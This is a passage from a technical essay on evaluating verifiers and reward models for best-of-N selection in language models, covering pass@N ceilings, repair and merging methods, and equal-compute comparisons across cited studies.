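A verifier should be tested on how well it ranks answers to the same problem, since only that ability helps selection. Pooling scores across problems can make a verifier look better than it is, because the verifier may give high scores to every answer on an easy problem. Iyengar found this with a verifier for software patches on SWE-bench Verified, where the area under the ROC curve was 0.79 when all the issues were pooled but 0.75 within individual issues.

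Pairs say little about what happens in a large pool, where one misleading answer with a very high score can beat many good ones. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used pairs together with a test that covers this case. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model on a reward model's scores, and they wanted a cheaper way to judge reward models than running the whole training process each time. Four language models answered up to 500 questions from each of five benchmarks 32 times. Frick and colleagues then did the following:

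1. They dropped questions on which all the answers were right or all were wrong.
2. They usually dropped questions with fewer than 10% or more than 90% correct answers as well, partly to exclude lucky guesses.
3. For every K from 1 to 32, they measured how often the reward model's top choice among K answers was correct.
4. They compared this best-of-K curve with the ground-truth curve, which is the ceiling at each K.

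The shape of the curve shows which kind of mistake a verifier makes, but the final gap at K = 32 does not. When the curve rises more slowly than the ceiling, the verifier is missing many correct answers, and when it rises and then falls, the verifier is giving its highest scores to wrong answers. Many of the reward models showed this decline on MBPP-Plus, a programming benchmark.

The filter in step 2 removes the questions that a generator rarely gets right, which account for most of the ceiling's growth at large N. A reward model could therefore do well on this test and still be unable to find the one correct answer among 100 wrong ones.

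The results also show that a verifier's quality depends on the task. Claude 3.5, used as a judge, picked the correct answer in 86% of the pairs from MATH but only 54% of those from MBPP-Plus. A small reward model, Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, scored 68% and 74%. On GPQA, no model tested exceeded 63%. These models are now old, but the method still applies.

### Whose mistakes should the verifier judge?

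The acceptance rates t and f describe a verifier more directly than a gap does. Lu and colleagues distinguish these rates from verifier gain, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the generator's accuracy. Verifier gain predicts how much repeated sampling with a verifier will help, and it matched real experiments more closely when the experiments allowed up to ten attempts than when they allowed three. But it depends on the generator as well as the verifier, so the 90/10 verifier has a gain of 49 points with the weaker generator and 17 with the stronger one.

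In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested verifiers without a generator, using explanations of access-control decisions, which allow or block an action according to fixed rules. A program can calculate exactly which facts led to a decision, so it can score any explanation. They wrote some explanations that were accurate, some padded with irrelevant facts and some that were wrong, then measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half.

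A verifier that checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision was no better than chance at telling good explanations from bad ones (50.4%), because both usually stated the same decision. Another verifier, which checked whether the cited facts were enough to justify the decision, preferred the worse explanation 20.8% of the time because it didn't penalise padding. These results identify a specific weakness in each verifier and don't depend on a generator's accuracy.

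Artificial mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, which is a drawback of testing a verifier on them. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that a verifier's false-accept rate varies from one answer to another. A verifier may catch random errors reliably but accept the kind of error that a particular generator tends to make. The paper therefore recommends measuring the rate on the generator's own mistakes. The generator's own answers are best for predicting how well the two will work together, though fixed examples remain the best way to find out what a verifier can't detect.

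Some changes in a verifier's false-accept rate don't affect best-of-N. Iyengar compared how 19 reward models scored wrong answers from two Llama-3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted wrong answers from the larger model more often. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, that number fell to 9. The reward models had mostly given higher scores to everything the larger model wrote. Such a shift changes which answers pass a fixed threshold, but it doesn't affect best-of-N with a single generator, because the ranking of the candidates stays the same.

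### What the gap is good for

The gap is still useful for comparing verifiers when choosing one for a particular generator and task. On one stored pool, the ceiling is the same for every verifier, so the verifier with the smallest gap always returns the most correct answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues use the gap this way to evaluate verification methods.

The ranking may not carry over to other tasks. Iyengar compared two ways of selecting from stored Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answers, using either the combined score from Weaver, Saad-Falcon and colleagues' system, or language-model judges. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86% to 93% of the time, depending on the number of candidates, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA, a single call to a judge was right 46% to 49% of the time, compared with about 43% for the Weaver score.

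The gap is also the most that any replacement verifier could gain by choosing from the same pool, regardless of how the verifier works. Hu recommends measuring how much selection could gain before building a verifier. On GPQA-Diamond, 594 sets of five answers were enough to show that a perfect selector would gain only 3 points over the first answer.

A large gap is harder to interpret. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) measures how much of the distance between pass@1 and the ceiling a selector recovers, and treats a large distance with low recovery as the sign of a selection bottleneck. This correctly locates the loss in the step where the system chooses an answer, but it doesn't show whether the verifier judged badly, lacked the evidence it needed, or passed over an answer that was right only by luck.

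Running a second verifier on the same pool can show that part of the gap comes from the first verifier. On Video-Holmes, Phi-3.5-Vision was 27 points below the ceiling. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 9 points higher than Phi-3.5-Vision, even without credit for answers from outside the pool. GPT-5.6 Sol was shown slightly more of each video, but Phi-3.5-Vision became less accurate when given more frames, so a lack of frames doesn't explain the difference. At least 9 of the 27 points were therefore lost because Phi-3.5-Vision is a weak verifier. A better verifier might recover the other 18, or they might depend on lucky guesses and on details that the sampled frames don't show.

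## Can a system score above the ceiling?

Yes, because the ceiling limits only systems that return one of the N samples. A system can be right when all N samples are wrong if it writes a new answer after reading them, revises them in response to a verifier's criticism, or lets the verifier give an answer that isn't among them. But such a system also makes extra attempts at the problem, and pass@N rises with the number of attempts. A score above the original ceiling therefore doesn't prove that reading the samples helped.

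### Turning criticism into new candidates

A verifier's output often contains more than a score. It may identify a missed requirement or an input on which a program fails, but best-of-N uses only the ranking. Tomihari and Ichikawa use the rest to write new candidates. In their method, Verify-Repair-Reselect, one language model generates, judges and repairs the answers:

1. The model derives criteria for a correct answer from the problem statement, before it sees any candidate. Some criteria are fixed for the whole benchmark.
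2. It judges whether each candidate satisfies or violates each criterion, or whether the evidence leaves this unknown. The judgements determine a winner and a runner-up.
3. If every candidate scores below 0.5, or at least three judgements on essential criteria are unknown, the model writes three more candidates. One repairs the winner, one repairs the runner-up, and one tries a new approach. The prompts list the suspected faults but tell the model to treat them as hypotheses.
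4. The system discards duplicates and incomplete answers, along with any program that doesn't compile or fails a public test.
5. The model judges the remaining new candidates and the original winner by the same criteria, and the system returns the best one.

The ceiling in this study is the pass@N of the initial pool, before any repair. The table shows results for LiveCodeBench's 1,055 programming problems, with five initial candidates each. "Selection alone" is the LLM-as-a-Verifier method of Kwok and colleagues.

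| Number of problems | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No correct initial candidate | 117 | 215 |
| Solved among these | 18 (15.4%) | 7 (3.3%) |
| Solved in total by selection alone | 924 | 829 |
| Solved in total with repair | 938 | 839 |
| Initial ceiling | 938 | 840 |

The method solved problems that no selector could have solved, but its total never exceeded the ceiling. Gemma's 18 recoveries only offset 18 problems where the initial pool held a correct program but the final answer was wrong. Across two models and eight benchmarks, repair beat selection alone in nine of 16 cases, tied in four and did worse in three.

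### Merging several solutions

A model can also read several solutions and write a new one that draws on all of them. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to do this by rewarding it whenever the merged answer was correct. The training data included many sets of solutions whose most common answer was wrong, so that copying the majority would often fail.

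The table shows its accuracy on four mathematics competitions with 30 problems each. Qwen3-1.7B wrote eight candidates per problem, either with or without long reasoning before the answer.

| Competition | Vote, long reasoning | Merged | Ceiling | Vote, no long reasoning | Merged | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 67.9% | 70.7% | 76.5% | 18.1% | 30.0% | 32.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 45.9% | 50.0% | 61.4% | 15.4% | 19.8% | 24.5% |
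| HMMT 2024 | 29.0% | 33.3% | 36.7% | 8.8% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| HMMT 2025 | 26.7% | 32.1% | 44.3% | 7.3% | 12.8% | 14.1% |

With long-reasoning candidates, merging closed between 27% and 57% of the headroom, so a perfect selector would have done better. The score exceeded the ceiling only on HMMT 2024 without long reasoning.

Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, repeat the merging. They start with 16 solutions. In each round, the model writes 16 new ones, reading four random solutions from the previous round before writing each. After ten steps, the system returns one solution at random. On AIME 2025, this method raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 from 43.9% to 73.2%.

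Over the rounds, the average accuracy of the solutions approached their pass@N, which Venkatraman and colleagues describe as an upper bound. Pass@N stayed roughly level on the mathematics benchmarks and fell by 6% to 8% on LiveCodeBench. On balance, then, repeated merging worked much like a good selector, in that it spread correct answers that were already present and did not increase the number of problems with a correct solution.

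### Feeding high-scoring answers back into the prompt

Best-of-N uses the reward model only after all the answers exist. Yu, Di and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, use its scores during sampling:

1. Sample an answer and score it with the reward model.
2. If the score reaches a threshold, add the answer to the prompt, keeping only the most recent few.
3. Sample the next answer from the new prompt, and repeat until there are N answers.
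4. Return the answer with the highest score.

The theory behind the method treats a language model as a mixture of writers with different styles. Suppose a generator writes carefully 10% of the time and hastily otherwise. Careful answers are right 30% of the time and hasty ones 2%, so a fresh sample is right 4.8% of the time. Suppose also that 40% of careful answers and 5% of hasty ones are wrong but score above the threshold. Putting one of these near misses in the prompt raises the chance that the next answer is careful from 10% to 47%, and the chance that it is right from 4.8% to 15.2%.

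The system can exceed the ceiling of N independent samples only if near misses also pass the threshold. If only correct answers passed, the pool would already contain a correct answer by the time the prompt changed. Later samples might be correct more often, which would make selection easier, but the number of problems with a correct candidate would stay the same.

Yu and colleagues prove that their method can need fewer samples than best-of-N on hard problems, provided that a high score reliably indicates the best style. If it doesn't, the feedback can reinforce the reward model's mistakes. In experiments with the same reward model and the same N, the method generally beat best-of-N. As N grew, its lead held or widened on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, but best-of-N gradually caught up on GPQA-Diamond, AMC 2023 and AIME 2025. The experiments didn't compare the method with pass@N, so they don't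 show whether it exceeded the ceiling. Even at the same N, the two methods don't use exactly the same amount of computation, because Yu and colleagues' method also requires the model to read the answers in the prompt.

### Counting the extra attempts

Suppose a generator always solves 50 of 100 problems and has a 20% chance per attempt on each of the other 50. With four candidates, the ceiling is 79.5%. A merging system reads the four candidates and writes a fifth answer. If any candidate is correct, the system copies it, and otherwise it makes a fresh attempt at the problem. On average, 20.5 problems have no correct candidate, and the system solves 20% of them, or 4.1. Its score is 83.6%, apparently 4.1 points above the ceiling.

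But the system made five attempts, and pass@5 for this generator is also 83.6%. The system exceeded the ceiling only because it made an extra attempt, and it never combined anything. A fair test of whether a system exceeds the ceiling therefore gives plain sampling the same amount of computation and recalculates pass@N at that larger budget.

A published result fails this test. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Refine*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model both to solve problems and to merge its own solutions. On AIME 2024, merging two candidates gave 63.2%, slightly above the pass@2 of 62.5%. Merging takes a third generation, so the right comparison is pass@3. If p is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, a lower bound follows from the published figures:

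1. The first attempt solves an average of p, which is 50.1%.
2. The second adds an average of p(1 − p), which is 62.5 − 50.1 = 12.4 points.
3. The third adds an average of p(1 − p)². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at least 12.4² / 50.1 = 3.1 points.

Pass@3 is therefore at least 65.6%, so the score no longer exceeds the ceiling. The same is true when counting tokens instead of attempts. The model wrote about two thirds as many tokens when merging four candidates as when writing a fresh solution. If merging two takes as many tokens as merging four, plain sampling could use those tokens for a third attempt on two thirds of the problems, which would raise its ceiling to at least 64.6%.

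The HMMT 2024 exception has a different explanation. The merging model reasons at length before answering, but the model that wrote the candidates didn't. A single fresh answer from Qwen3-1.7B with long reasoning is right 22.5% of the time, compared with 17.0% for the merged answer. The fresh answer takes about 11,000 tokens, so this isn't an equal-compute comparison, but it shows that the 16.1% ceiling was low because the candidates were written without long reasoning.

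For Verify-Repair-Reselect, the fair comparison is pass@8, since the method adds up to three candidates to the original five. Tomihari and Ichikawa don't report it. If each fresh attempt had a 5.4% chance of success, three would solve 15.4% of Gemma's 117 failed problems. Five attempts at that rate would all fail 76% of the time, so the original five failures don't rule out that rate. Plain sampling might therefore have recovered as many problems as the repairs did. The repairs could also be twice as long as the original answers.

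### Do wrong candidates help?

Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, tested whether reading candidates helps. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 either merged four candidates or solved the problem again without seeing them, using problems from AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

| Correct candidates out of 4 | Merged | Fresh attempt | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
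| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

When all four candidates were wrong, merging still found the correct answer 15.5% of the time, but a fresh attempt did better. The wrong candidates therefore lowered accuracy on average, and the 15.5% does not show that the model built correct solutions from flawed parts. Solutions to unrelated problems also lowered accuracy, which suggests that a long, distracting prompt may be part of the cause.

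This result is limited because it depends on about 20 problems where the two methods differed, and the model had no special training in merging. Both methods had the same output limit, but fresh attempts averaged 8,310 tokens and merged answers only 1,737, so some of the harm may come from the model doing less work of its own. Merging did, however, also require reading almost 19,000 tokens. Stronger models show a similar weakness. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2025) found that passing only incorrect candidates to the next round greatly reduced accuracy, more for o3-mini than for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

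Merging can produce answers that fresh attempts can't. Farmanfarmaian also built a task whose answer was the sum of two numbers, each supplied by a different wrong candidate. Merging solved it 76.7% of the time, and fresh attempts never did. This proves that merging can combine useful fragments from wrong candidates, but not that such fragments are common in real pools.

None of these studies reports a score above the ceiling recalculated for the full budget, a demanding standard because a selector would have to be perfect to reach it. Users choosing between real systems need to know whether merging beats voting or best-of-N with the same compute, and the evidence on that question is more favourable. On AIME 2024, Wang and colleagues scored 66.0% by merging four candidates, compared with 60.7% for a vote over five and 59.2% for best-of-5. Venkatraman and colleagues scored 73.2% by merging,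 compared with 68.3% for a vote with the same budget of 160 generations, though merging also involves reading much longer prompts.

### What a small selection gap leaves open

When selection already scores close to the ceiling, a system can't gain much by picking better among the same candidates, but it could still gain a lot by making better use of the verifier's information. With Gemma on LiveCodeBench, selection alone solved 924 problems and the ceiling was 938, so a perfect selector could have added only 14. Repair solved 18 of the 117 problems that had no correct candidate.

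To test whether the verifier's criticism causes such gains, an experiment has to compare revisions made with and without it. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for a system in which a model repeatedly criticises and corrects eight solutions and then takes a vote. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 29.4% with a plain vote over eight samples, 55.6% with revisions but no criticism, and 58.0% with revisions and criticism. For the stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the scores were 79.0%, 80.4% and 81.6%.

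Criticism therefore accounted for only 2.4 of the 28.6 points the weaker model gained, and 1.2 of the 2.6 the stronger one gained. The full system makes 104 calls to the model per problem, while the plain vote makes eight. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't give the vote an equal budget, so some of the remaining gain may come from the extra computation.
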